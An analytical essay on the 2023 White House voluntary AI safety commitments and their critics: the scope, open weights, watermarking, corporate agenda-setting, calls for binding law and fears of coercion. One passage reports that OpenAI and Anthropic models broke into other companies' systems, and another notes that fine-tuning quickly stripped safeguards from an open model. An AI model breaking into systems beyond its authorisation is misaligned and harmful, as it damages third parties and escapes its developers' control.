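The change to the scope clause received little attention. Axios, FedScoop and Gizmodo did not mention it, and NVIDIA described its promises as the eight agreements released in July. Yet the September White House text partly met Warner's main request, because it could cover models well below the frontier.

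The new clause still excluded products already on the market, which Warner had wanted it to cover. It also suited some of the new signatories poorly. Wang and colleagues observed that certain promises, such as protecting model weights, seemed inappropriate for companies that largely do not develop models. A company that only adapts or resells other developers' models has no "most advanced model" of its own to compare with, so the scoped promises may never apply to it.

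### Open-weight models

Paul Scharre, the executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, found "a gaping hole" in the wording on model weights, because companies could still publish them and others could then remove the safeguards. Meta had released its language model Llama 2 the week before, and an uncensored version of one of its variants appeared online within a day.

People can do this through fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples. Fist concluded that many of the other promises would become "much less valuable" if companies could publish the weights of frontier models. Red-teaming shows how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, and protecting the weights from theft has little point if the company then publishes them.

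Michael Depp, a CNAS research associate, saw a related problem with the promise to reward people who report flaws. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a reported flaw for every user at once. But people who have downloaded a model each have to update their own copy, and a badly handled report may mainly alert attackers to the flaw.

The scope clause widened the gap. Meta had already released Llama 2 when it signed, so the scoped promises did not cover that model, and they would not cover its successor unless it was more powerful than the best models available at the time. Meta could have published a series of open-weight models just below that level, and the commitments would not have required it to red-team any of them.

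According to Ee and O'Brien, defenders of open release argued that it helps outsiders hold developers to account, lets many people look for safety problems, and lets researchers study a model without asking the company for permission. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the announcement contained no consensus on open release, since the seven companies had very different practices and commercial interests. Meta would probably not have signed if the commitments had banned open weights. It might still have signed if they had included a smaller promise to test, before publishing a model's weights, how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and to report the result. Each company would still have decided for itself whether to release the weights.

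### AI-generated text

The watermarking promise did not cover text. Caleb Withers, a research assistant at CNAS, called this "a missed opportunity" to encourage work on watermarking text, because the most powerful systems of the time mainly produced text. He did not think watermarks would stop someone determined to deceive, who could paraphrase a marked passage or edit a marked image until the watermark disappeared.

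That weakness is a good reason not to promise a reliable text watermark by a certain date, but the companies could still have promised to research the problem instead of leaving text out altogether. They promised to work with others on a technical framework for identifying AI-generated audio and images, and could easily have added text to that commitment. Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether technical or political difficulties had kept it out.

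The omission made the promise very easy for some companies to keep. Wang and colleagues gave fourteen of the sixteen signatories full marks for watermarking and provenance, but only eight of the sixteen made models that produce audio or images. Many of the others got full marks because they had nothing to label. A company could fully comply even if its chatbot wrote millions of unmarked product reviews.

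### The case for a narrow scope

Fist, who had described the exclusions most precisely, also gave the main practical argument for them. He thought it important to regulate narrow systems too, but considered it "near impossible" to get voluntary promises from everyone who could build them. Far fewer companies could build a frontier model, because that took rare expertise and enormous computing power, and the seven that signed in July included most of them. The same number of signatures would have covered only a small part of the market for narrow systems.

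Other supporters thought the newest models deserved the most attention. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* strongly supported the commitments and singled out red-teaming for dangerous capabilities such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. Ee and O'Brien thought it notable that the White House had explicitly targeted frontier models at all. Withers observed that there was no straightforward way to find every dangerous thing such a system could do. This supports starting with the strongest models, because people had already used GPT-4 for months and found many of its faults, whereas nobody outside the developer would have tried its successor.

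These arguments explain why the White House did not seek promises from every AI developer. They are less convincing as an answer to Warner, who asked the same seven companies to cover more of their own products. Running a full set of weapons tests on every minor update would have wasted money, but the promises did not all need the same threshold. Companies could have limited the expensive tests to frontier models while publishing a short report on every product they sold and accepting reports of flaws in it.

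The September text is further evidence that the July scope was narrower than it had to be. Within eight weeks, officials persuaded eight companies to accept a threshold that most of them could reach with their next important model. The July companies might have refused the same wording because they had more models and more to lose, but the public record does not show whether officials proposed it.

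A later administration defined the threshold differently. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" that Trump ordered in June 2026. Companies may assess their models against a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, which identifies the models that the framework covers. This avoids the argument over the word "current", because a model's status depends on what it can do and not on whether a rival has just released something better. But the benchmark deals only with cyber capabilities, so it would not have met Warner's concern about everyday misuse. And because it is classified, the public cannot check whether a particular model should be covered, whereas anyone could at least argue about that under the 2023 clauses.

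## The complaint that the companies set the agenda

Senator Warner wanted the companies' promises to cover more of their models and more kinds of abuse. Other critics thought the list was so short because the White House had worked it out with the companies that would have to keep the promises, and companies rarely volunteer for anything that would burden them much. If they were right, clearer wording and a wider scope clause would still have left out some important subjects.

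### Amba Kak's argument

Amba Kak, who ran a research group called the AI Now Institute, made this objection in a short press statement in July 2023. It has four steps:

1. The talks were closed. Officials had settled the safeguards with "corporate actors" behind closed doors, and Kak wanted a much wider public debate.
2. The choice of participants affected the result. A public debate would raise issues that companies would almost certainly not take on voluntarily, because the answers might hurt their business models. The list therefore covered problems that were "comfortable to business as usual".
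3. Important subjects were missing. Kak named competition and the discriminatory effects of AI systems.
4. Research was a poor substitute for action. The companies had promised to research privacy and bias, but plenty of research on both already existed. Kak wanted accountability instead.

The last step is convincing where a fault is already well known. In TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, gave the example of a hiring algorithm at Amazon that had discriminated against women because most of its data came from white men's résumés. Amazon signed the commitments nine days after Wiley met with Harris, and it hardly needed more research to know that a hiring model can learn prejudice from old résumés. But newer models raise new questions. A chatbot that helps managers write staff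 appraisals could be biased in ways that nobody would find by studying résumé-ranking software.

Kak also understated what the companies had promised about bias. Besides doing research, they agreed to red-team new models for bias and discrimination and to discuss fairness in their public reports. But these promises gave nobody outside a company the power to make it fix a biased model, which was the accountability Kak wanted.

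*Big Tech's voluntary commitment to responsible AI offers false assurances*, a newspaper commentary published the following month, was harsher about the companies themselves. In it, Mohammad Hosseini, a postdoctoral scholar at Northwestern University's medical school, called voluntary promises from such companies "more like a joke than anything serious". Hosseini accused Google and Amazon of union-busting and Microsoft and OpenAI of violating copyright, and asked why companies that got round binding laws would respect a voluntary list. Hosseini argued that they could interpret each promise loosely whenever it threatened their profits, and use competition with China as an excuse. Hosseini feared that the public would feel safer although nothing had changed, and wanted monitoring and sanctions.

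Hosseini also found it odd that the July document had no letterhead, author, signature or date and did not mention the White House. This is accurate, although the cover page refers to the "Biden-Harris Administration". The missing author matters a little for Kak's argument, because readers cannot tell which sentences came from officials and which from the companies.

### Who took part

Officials did meet other groups before the announcement, but separately from the companies. On 30 June they held a listening session with eleven union representatives, according to a White House readout (2023). The unions described employers using AI to track the pace of work, cut jobs and make schedules less predictable. They asked for workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI.

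On 12 July Vice President Harris met ten consumer, labour and civil-rights leaders, including Wiley and the heads of the AFL-CIO union federation, the AARP, which represents older Americans, and the National Fair Housing Alliance. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warned Harris that attention to generative AI and to the long-term risks of very capable models could distract from harms that AI was already causing, according to her published remarks (CDT, 2023). People at the meeting also raised police use of AI. Reeve Givens told CyberScoop that the White House gave no immediate response on that subject (*Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI*).

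These meetings show that officials had heard about the missing subjects, but not that the unions and rights groups had any part in writing the commitments. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, accepted that company leaders should join the conversation but told Michigan Public that "they should not be leading the conversation". In Northeastern University's *Leading Tech Companies Sign White House Pledge*, Beth Noveck called the deal a step in the right direction but also "a wasted opportunity", because officials could easily have asked companies to involve citizens in developing their products.

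The companies could not have promised much of what the rights groups wanted. Reeve Givens asked for rules on which AI tools federal agencies could buy, a directive against discrimination in federally funded programmes, and more enforcement by regulators. Only the government could do these things, so their absence from the companies' commitments does not mean that officials had ignored them.

The White House did publish the 2023 commitments, so Kak could read the list and point out what was missing. Three years later, officials were even less open about the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House then reviewed the framework with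 a larger group of companies and had no plans to publish it.

### Harms named and omitted

The table compares the July text with the main subjects that critics raised. The promises on testing, reports and watermarks apply only to models that the scope clause covers.

| Subject | What the companies promised | What they did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | To test whether models make them easier to develop or use | To hold back a model that does badly |
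| Cyberattacks | To test for them, and to support AI that combats them | To hold back a model that does badly |
| Bias and discrimination | To test for them, discuss them in public reports and research them | To reduce them by any amount, or to help people they harm |
| Fraud and fake media | To mark AI-generated audio and images | To mark text |
| Privacy | To research it and generally "advance" it | To limit the personal data they collect or train on |
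| Children | To protect them, in general terms | Any particular safeguard |
| Workers | To support education and training | Anything about job losses or monitoring at work |
| Copyright and training data | Nothing | To disclose sources, ask permission or pay |
| Competition | Nothing | Any limit on their market power |

The subjects near the top come with tests, which can at least produce a result, while those in the middle come mostly with research or general aims.

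The list would have done little for some of the people discussed at the July meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), the leaders described scammers using AI against older people, a biased algorithm that kept women from getting job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse staff to skip breaks and work too fast.

- A watermark might help someone recognise a cloned voice in a recording, if the scammer had used a signatory's tool. It would not help with a scam email.
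- Software that only ranks job applicants does not generate anything, so the scope clause excludes it. If an employer instead used a new frontier model, the developer would have tested it for bias and published something about the results. The rejected applicant would still have no promise of an explanation or an appeal.
- The trackers are outside the scope too, and no commitment deals with how employers monitor staff.

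### Artists and training data

Artists had a more direct complaint against the companies, because generative models are trained on existing pictures, writing and music. The illustrator Karla Ortiz told a Senate subcommittee on 12 July that companies were using artists' work "without consent, credit, or compensation" and that her livelihood was under threat. She asked Congress to strengthen the Copyright Act's distinction between human and machine-made work. Representatives of Adobe and Stability AI, which both signed the commitments that September, also testified.

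Hyperallergic's *Artists Skeptical of US Agreements with AI Companies* collected reactions after the July announcement. Deana Igelsrud of the Concept Art Association, which supports artists who design characters and settings, complained that the White House had left creators out of the conversation "entirely", although their work "props up this entire new industry". Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago computer scientist, thought officials seemed "oblivious to the real risks at stake". He had led work on Glaze, a tool that slightly alters an image to stop AI models from copying the artist's style.

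Igelsrud's "entirely" is too strong. Unions for actors, screenwriters and stage and film crews attended the listening session on 30 June, and the White House recorded their concern that AI threatened creators' ownership of their voices and likenesses and their ability to benefit from their work. But Igelsrud was right about the list, which addresses none of these concerns. The detailed text uses "intellectual property" only for the companies' own property, when they promise to guard their model weights as carefully as their most valuable trade secrets.

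Supporters of the deal noticed the gap as well. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out that the companies had not agreed to disclose their training data, which probably contained a lot of copyrighted material, and suggested data sharing as a future commitment. Google, Meta and OpenAI already faced lawsuits over alleged copyright infringement or misuse of user information, which gave them a good reason not to disclose that data. Training data is therefore probably the best example of Kak's second step.

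### Competition

Kak explained the competition point more fully that November, at a summit on AI safety in Britain. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she argued that a few companies had accumulated most of the data, computing power, talent and capital, and warned that they could gain even more control over the economy. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, had similarly argued in July that established companies could shape an agreement like this one to suit themselves, while newcomers had no say.

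The promises put almost no burden on newcomers, which did not have to sign them. The worry about newcomers would make more sense if Congress turned the promises into law. Some smaller competitors feared that they could not afford to comply with the rules then under discussion, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other firms agree to AI safeguards*. The report also said that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had gone beyond the commitments by supporting licences for highly capable models. Licensing could keep dangerous models off the market, but it could also protect companies that already had licences from new competitors.

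The commitment to share information encourages rivals to cooperate. Researchers had worried that antitrust law might prevent companies from working together on safety, and Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might ease that concern. Cooperation is useful if one company discovers a new way around safeguards and warns the others. But it also brings the leading companies together for discussions, and the list contains no promise about what they will not discuss.

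However, a deal of this kind was always unlikely to cover competition. Seven rivals can agree more easily on how to test for bioweapons risks than on how to limit their own market power, and an agreement among competitors about how to compete could itself harm competition. The omission of competition is therefore weaker evidence of company influence than the omission of training data.

### Which risks came first

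Emily Bender told Tech Brew that two of the five red-teaming areas, tool use and self-replication, did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". She suspected that they came from hype about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) and from a "weird fantasy world" in which such a system becomes sentient or autonomous and takes over.

She was wrong about tool use. Forlini reported that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. A model needs access to computers and networks to do this, but it does not need to be sentient. These incidents are weaker evidence about self-replication, since breaking into a company's systems is different from a model making a working copy of itself.

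Some evidence in 2023 also supported putting weapons and cyberattacks first. In *Noteworthy* (2023), a line-by-line commentary on the fact sheet from the think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers described researchers who had reversed the aim of an AI drug-discovery tool and used it to produce thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them new. Another team had built a system on GPT-4 that could plan and carry out scientific experiments, including some that involved making chemical weapons. The drug-discovery tool probably fell outside the scope clause, though.

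The Center for AI Safety argued that models often develop unexpected abilities during training, so companies need to screen them for anything that could cause a catastrophe. This is a good reason to test for rare but severe harms before release, because a company cannot undo an epidemic. It can correct a biased model after people complain, although some will already have suffered.

Officials could also argue that the law already covered many of the other harms. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, told TheGrio that many of the things people feared from AI were "already against the law", and that four federal agencies had promised to enforce the law. On that reasoning, voluntary promises were most useful where few laws applied, such as in testing whether a new model could help with weapons. Wiley also wanted the government to enforce existing civil-rights law, but she thought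 companies should have to find and prevent discrimination, "because we'd rather prevent people from being harmed than litigate after they are".

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary guidelines that the White House published in 2022. In VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, he said that efforts like the July deal had a place alongside laws, because they helped companies learn how to organise themselves and showed that safeguards would not end innovation. By August, in Nextgov's *Lawmaker pushes AI companies for more safety and security commitments*, he was saying that the promises had to go beyond "a narrow safety and security framing" to civil rights, civil liberties and access to vital services. He also wanted them to cover anyone building systems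 that affect people's lives.

### How much the companies decided

The emphasis on security suited both the companies and the government. The companies had asked for a White House meeting on cybersecurity after their visit in May, according to the fact sheet in AGORA. Ee and O'Brien noted that senior officials had warned of China stealing AI models, that the government had already briefed leading labs on such threats, and that two senators had proposed a bill on whether AI could help people make bioweapons. Officials probably would have prioritized these risks without prompting. And according to Buchanan, the idea for public reports came from civil society.

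Kak's argument therefore explains what was missing better than what was included. Even for the missing subjects, it is hard to tell whether the companies refused to discuss them or officials never raised them. By September the criticisms were public and officials were negotiating with eight other companies, but the White House announced the same eight promises and added nothing on training data, working conditions or competition.

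## The demand for binding law, and the opposite fear of coercion

Most of the critics who found the promises vague, narrow or too convenient for the companies wanted Congress to pass a law. They variously complained that the commitments had no penalty for breaking them, no body to check compliance, and no duty on companies that had not signed. Some critics on the political right instead suspected that the White House had pressed the companies into signing and might later treat the promises as rules, although Congress had never passed them.

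### What a voluntary promise lacks

Penalties, inspectors and rules for companies that did not sign the commitments solve different problems. If Congress set a fine for skipping a safety test but appointed no inspectors, officials might learn of a skipped test only if an employee leaked the news. Inspectors with no power to fine could publish their findings, but a company that cared little about its reputation could ignore them. Even with fines and inspectors, a developer that had not signed could release an untested model if the law covered only signers.

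The privacy group EPIC pointed out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House had not described any way of holding the companies accountable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July that the government should "go beyond the voluntary steps" and force companies to withdraw any system that broke the rules, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists build biological weapons. According to the official hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), he estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into companies trying to build human-level AI, far more than any government agency could spend on safety research. He argued that a company might go out of business if it had to keep its product off the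 market until it could prove the fault would never recur, so it would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding its systems.

Tim Fist of CNAS had asked for ways for companies to prove they had kept their promises. He did not describe one, but a company could, for example, let a trusted outside team try to steal its model weights, then publish only whether the team had succeeded. This would tell the public something about the company's security without showing thieves how it worked. Such a test would not have needed a law, although a company that expected to fail would have had little reason to agree to it.

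The senators heard that Anthropic had worked for months with leading biosecurity experts to find out whether its model could help someone misuse biology. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, understood that another company had given the same task to graduate students. Both companies could say that they had red-teamed their models, which shows why such claims need checking. Blumenthal called this "an example of how voluntary nonspecific commitments are insufficient" and warned that companies under economic pressure could cut corners.

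Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that testers needed considerable expertise but did not want to criticise other companies. He thought it was more important for officials to be able to change the rules when a test proved unreliable. He also warned that the science of testing AI was at an early stage, and that without good measurements any regulation would be "a rubber stamp". Inspectors with legal powers would therefore have faced the same problem as the companies' own testers.

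The third gap was that companies could stay out. Robert Seamans of New York University, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House*, noted that Apple and Elon Musk's xAI had not joined in July. According to Michigan Public, a White House official told reporters that other companies would see that "they also have an obligation" to meet the same standards, but added that they "may choose" to join. Because joining was optional, the commitments did not protect companies that spent time and money on tests from rivals that skipped them.

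Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research at the University of Montreal, described a similar problem to the senators. He said social media companies would not make users prove their identity, because some people would then not bother to sign up. But he expected the companies to be happy with the rule if the government imposed it on all of them. Bengio also suspected that the seven signatories had different ideas of what made a system dangerous, and he wanted the government to define this and keep the definition current. Without a shared definition, companies that sincerely kept the same promise might apply it to different models.

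### Campaign groups praised the step and asked for a law

Groups that regularly criticise large technology companies responded fairly warmly to the announcement. Caitriona Fitzgerald, EPIC's deputy director, appreciated the administration's effort to put safeguards on AI, but wrote that voluntary promises from large technology companies were "not enough" and that the administration agreed (EPIC, 2023). She asked Congress and federal regulators for enforceable rules to make AI fair and transparent and to protect privacy and civil rights.

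Nicole Gill, who ran the campaign group Accountable Tech, also applauded the administration. In *Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), she called outside testing, watermarks, public reports and more research important first steps, but "no substitute" for action by the president and Congress. She wanted to require companies to prove a product was safe before releasing it. This goes well beyond the July promises, which did not tie a model's release to its test results.

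Gill was unusual in listing things the government could do without waiting for a new law. Officials could enforce existing laws against voter suppression and foreign interference in elections, and clarify that deceptive AI advertisements broke the Federal Election Commission's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. They could also use rules the FTC was considering on commercial surveillance. With the 2024 elections approaching, these requests were more practical than a comprehensive AI law, though they would have done little about the dangers of frontier models.

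James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, which advises families on media and technology, commended Biden's leadership but distrusted the companies. In *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023), he wrote that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". He thought social media had shown that companies offer "lip service" and then put profits first. Common Sense Media announced in the same week that it would rate and review AI products itself. Such ratings would offer parents some outside checking, but reviewers would not be able to see a company's security or its private test results.

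Paul Barrett, deputy director of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considered testing before release the best part of the deal. He told VentureBeat that testing first was better than waiting for safety problems to appear "in the wild". Because nobody could enforce the promise, he wanted Congress to move promptly on a law requiring transparency, privacy protections and more research into the risks of generative AI.

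Two of Fist's colleagues at CNAS also thought binding rules had to follow. Paul Scharre called the promises a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations". Michael Depp complained that the Biden administration's many AI initiatives, including a political declaration on military uses and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, were mostly "nonbinding statements or voluntary frameworks". He wrote that going further would require action by Congress and international agreements on more than principles.

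These groups could consistently praise the commitments and still ask for binding law, since an unenforceable promise can be better than none. But their praise carried a risk, because a busy legislator may remember that well-known critics called the deal a good first step and forget that they also asked for a second.

### How legislators reacted

Members of Congress mostly responded in the same way. Blumenthal tweeted that the White House guidelines were "a sound start, but unspecific & voluntary — insufficient without new laws". According to Axios, three other senators made similar comments:

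- Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it was essential for Congress to pass further laws "before it's too late".
- Amy Klobuchar was glad that the administration had obtained promises from the major companies, "but congressional action is needed". She was already leading work on a bill about AI-generated disinformation in elections.
- Angus King, an independent from Maine, especially liked the promise to develop watermarks but wanted more.

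Mark Warner, as his letters show, also thought that responsibility for making laws lay with Congress.

At the hearing four days after the announcement, Blumenthal praised the companies for "eight profoundly significant commitments" but immediately called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". He complained that on some of the most serious issues, the companies had only said they would give attention to the problem. His complaint fairly describes the red-teaming promise in the detailed text.

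Blumenthal also saw the voluntary commitments as helping the case for a law, a point few other critics made. He argued that the commitments on testing and transparency showed that "these goals are achievable" and would not stifle innovation. A company that has publicly promised outside testing will find it harder to tell Congress that such testing is impossible or ruinously expensive.

The most openly distrustful legislator was Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who helped lead a group of House Democrats working on AI and was studying for a master's degree in machine learning. In the Washington Examiner's *Leading House Democrat advocates new agency to regulate AI* (2023), he called the deal "the first step towards self-regulation, which I don't trust", and doubted that the American people would trust it either. Beyer thought NIST, the standards agency, had the best existing guidance on how to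 use AI, but NIST could not penalise companies that ignored it, so he wanted a new agency with the power to regulate.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, cared more about courts than agencies. He told the hearing that rights on paper "don't mean anything" if people cannot enforce them in court. He and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal added that industries often capture the agencies meant to regulate them, and that private lawsuits are a good check on this. But he also wanted "a cop on the AI beat", an agency with real powers.

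In September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that would have supplied all three things critics found missing. According to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated models or models for high-risk situations. This requirement would apply whether or not a company had signed the White House commitments. The body could enforce the rules, and individuals could sue. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal called the framework a blueprint for "real, enforceable AI protections".

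Russell also warned the senators that a binding law, even one with a penalty, may change little if nobody enforces it. Automated sales calls to people on the federal Do Not Call list are illegal, yet he estimated that companies made hundreds of billions of them a year, and perhaps a trillion. Critics who compared the voluntary promises with a fully funded, promptly enforced law were setting a higher standard than many real laws meet.

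### The social media precedent

Legislators were suspicious partly because they had seen technology companies make promises before. Axios described a pattern in social media politics in which members of Congress proposed a bill and companies quickly announced a voluntary measure to show they could handle the problem themselves. Axios called this a tactic for preventing laws that companies considered "onerous, expensive or unnecessary". It named online privacy, content moderation and political advertising as areas where bills had failed after such promises.

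Political advertising is the best documented of these. In October 2017, while Congress was investigating how Russia had used social media to influence the 2016 election, Klobuchar, Warner and the Republican John McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act. The bill would have required online platforms to keep public copies of political advertisements and to tell voters who paid for each one, how much they paid and whom they targeted. Television stations already had similar duties. Within days of the bill's introduction, Twitter announced its own transparency policy. The campaign group Issue One responded with *Self-regulation is no substitution for congressional action on paid political ads*.

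A congressional staff member working on the bill told Quartz in March 2018 that Facebook's lobbyists were saying Congress did not need to pass it because the company was already "voluntarily complying" with most of the bill's requirements. Facebook also did not want responsibility for the public archive of advertisements. In the last quarter of 2017, the company spent nearly $3.1 million lobbying the federal government about this bill and other issues. The bill had 18 supporters in the Senate but had not left its committee.

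Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was friendlier to the bill that month, saying that he supported most of it and that Facebook would "implement most of it anyway", even though it did not seem likely to pass. Senator Mark Warner's office later listed Facebook and Twitter among the bill's supporters. The bill still stalled, as RIIPL's *Honest Ads Act*, a commentary from Rutgers University, complained after many congressional hearings on disinformation.

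This history explains why Klobuchar and Warner, who had both sponsored the bill, wanted more than promises from the AI companies. It is good evidence that a company will use a voluntary measure to argue against a law, but weaker evidence that the argument decides the outcome. Axios also blamed the failure of social media bills on party disputes, congressional leaders' lack of interest and intense lobbying. Hawley put much of the blame on Congress. He told the July hearing that senators talked a lot about regulating large technology companies, but that there had been "absolutely zero movement" to bring serious bills to a vote. In September he said that Congress had "outsourced" social media to the companies, according to the law firm Crowell's summary of a later hearing.

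### How a promise could delay a law

Voluntary promises can delay a law even if companies keep them. Suppose voters are worried about untested AI models and a senator proposes compulsory testing. The leading companies then promise to test their models voluntarily. The senator's bill would still add something, such as a penalty or a duty on other developers, but these additions seem less urgent than they did before the promise. The bill's costs have not changed, and its opponents have a new argument. Some voters lose interest, and the senator's colleagues spend their limited time on another problem.

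In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested part of this process with environmental rules, in experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, the people who usually demand strict rules. Participants first said how strongly they supported a measure such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary step companies might take and said again how strongly they supported the ban.

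The researchers varied whether companies promised to use 30% or 70% recycled material in their plastic containers, and whether half the industry or all of it took part. Fairly modest promises made all three groups less keen on strict government rules, and the effect was greatest when the whole industry joined.

Malhotra (2019) described simulations in which the number of participating companies affected how often the side that wanted regulation won. That side won in 68% of cases when no company acted voluntarily, 16% when every company made a weak promise, and 4% when every company made a strong one. Weak promises therefore achieved about four fifths of the reduction that strong ones did.

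This result should worry anyone who thought the AI commitments were broad but undemanding. In July the White House signed up most of the companies able to build a frontier model, and several of the promises required little that was new. But AI differs from plastic packaging, and people's answers in an experiment may not predict how legislators behave. The participants also did not have campaign groups and senators telling them, on the day of the announcement, that the promises were not enough. Nearly every legislator whose reaction Axios reported responded to the deal by asking for a law.

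*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical article in the Review of Economic Studies, models how companies, activists and regulators respond to one another. In its model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Whether the savings justify the delays for AI depends on how much harm companies could do in the meantime. Amodei told the senators that models might be able to fill in the missing steps of a biological attack within two or three years, which would make waiting dangerous.

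The failure of an AI bill would not by itself show that the commitments had delayed it, because Congress had failed to regulate social media for several reasons at once. Better evidence would be:

- lobbyists telling legislators that the commitments made a bill unnecessary, as Facebook's lobbyists reportedly did with the Honest Ads Act
- a legislator dropping or weakening a bill and giving the commitments as a reason
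- bills on subjects the commitments covered, such as testing, doing worse than similar bills on subjects they left out, such as training data

In 2023 some signatories publicly supported binding law. Amodei told the July hearing that "private action is not enough" and that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests, some run by outsiders, before companies could release them. He also said the watermarking promise needed a law to go with it, because a watermark lets someone detect that an image came from an AI system but does not oblige whoever publishes the image to tell viewers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework from Blumenthal and Hawley a "strong and positive" step that built on the commitments.

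Such public support does not guarantee a law. Facebook ended up supporting the Honest Ads Act, but the bill did not become law. A company can also support regulation in general and lobby against the details. Axios thought that most AI companies had accepted some regulation as inevitable and were approaching legislators early to make sure their ideas counted. If so, the main danger would be a law written around what the companies had already agreed to, rather than no law at all.

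### The White House's reply

Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said legislation was needed as well as the commitments. In the interview carried by Michigan Public, he promised to use "every lever" and added that "at the same time, we do need legislation". Officials said they were working closely with Congress on a law and would announce executive actions within weeks.

This answered the campaign groups' main demand but left all three gaps open in the meantime. The government can punish a company informally. Officials can criticise it in public, agencies can buy from its competitors, and regulators can investigate it under existing laws, including consumer law. But Zients did not say which of these he would use, or for what, so a company deciding whether to skip a test could not estimate the consequences of being caught. He also did not say who would check whether companies were keeping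 their promises, and officials could only hope that other developers would sign.

The White House and most of its critics therefore disagreed less about the goal than about what would happen before Congress acted. Officials expected the promises to cover that period. Steyer and Beyer had already watched companies promise to regulate themselves, and did not trust them to behave well in the meantime.

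### Critics on the right

Conservative and free-market critics disagreed about who had pressured whom, and three who spoke to the Daily Caller News Foundation for *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech* each reached a different conclusion.

Jake Denton, a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the deal "toothless". He saw no sign of enforcement and expected everything to continue "essentially as normal" while the administration took a "victory lap". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had hosted a fundraiser that Biden attended in June, and Denton said it was obvious that Microsoft was "calling the shots". The fundraiser is evidence of access, but it does not show that Microsoft wrote the promises, which six other companies also signed. Denton's complaint was otherwise close to that of Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's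 director, who thought the companies had got the deal they wanted.

Charles Sauer, president of the Market Institute, said the government was "strong-arming these companies". He expected the administration to keep asking them for more, and he called for a "separation of tech and state" in which the government would stay out of new inventions altogether. In his view, a binding law would have made things worse.

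Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, was more favourable. He called the promises "a good place to start" because the industry was moving faster than formal regulation could. At best, he said, they would give companies and legislators time to agree on which rules needed "the force of law". Hammond saw a possible benefit in the delay that critics feared. That benefit depended on legislators using the time to work out which tests were worth requiring.

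A few weeks later, Harold Furchtgott-Roth and Kirk Arner of the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, made the fullest argument about coercion in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation* (2023). They doubted that the agreement was voluntary at all. Companies that only wanted to make a promise, they argued, could have signed it online without sending executives to Washington. In their view, the White House planned and coordinated the event because no federal law governed the use of AI and the administration wished one did. They thought it "likely fair to assume" that officials had offered concessions to some companies and might have threatened any that refused.

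The trip to Washington is weak evidence of coercion. Executives had their own reasons to stand beside the president, and Axios wrote that the companies had earned a lot of goodwill at the White House. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner identified no threat or concession, and no retaliation against Apple or xAI, which had not signed. The deal also contained no deadlines, which officials would probably have obtained if they had successfully threatened seven powerful companies.

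But a government can apply pressure without an explicit threat. By July, Biden had called the executives in, and his officials were preparing an executive order and talking to Congress about a law. A company could reasonably have concluded that cooperating would give it more influence over both, and that refusing would bring unwelcome attention. It would have signed willingly in one sense, but might not have signed the same commitments if a trade association had asked.

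Furchtgott-Roth and Arner made a better argument about what could happen after the signing. They were alarmed that an anonymous FTC official had suggested, in a Washington Post report, that breaking the promises might count as a deceptive practice. They asked how this would work when the promises were so broad, and whether companies that had not signed could be liable too. Officials normally have to explain publicly how they will enforce a regulation or persuade Congress to pass a law, they wrote, but this one was hinting at punishment under an agreement that no legislature had approved.

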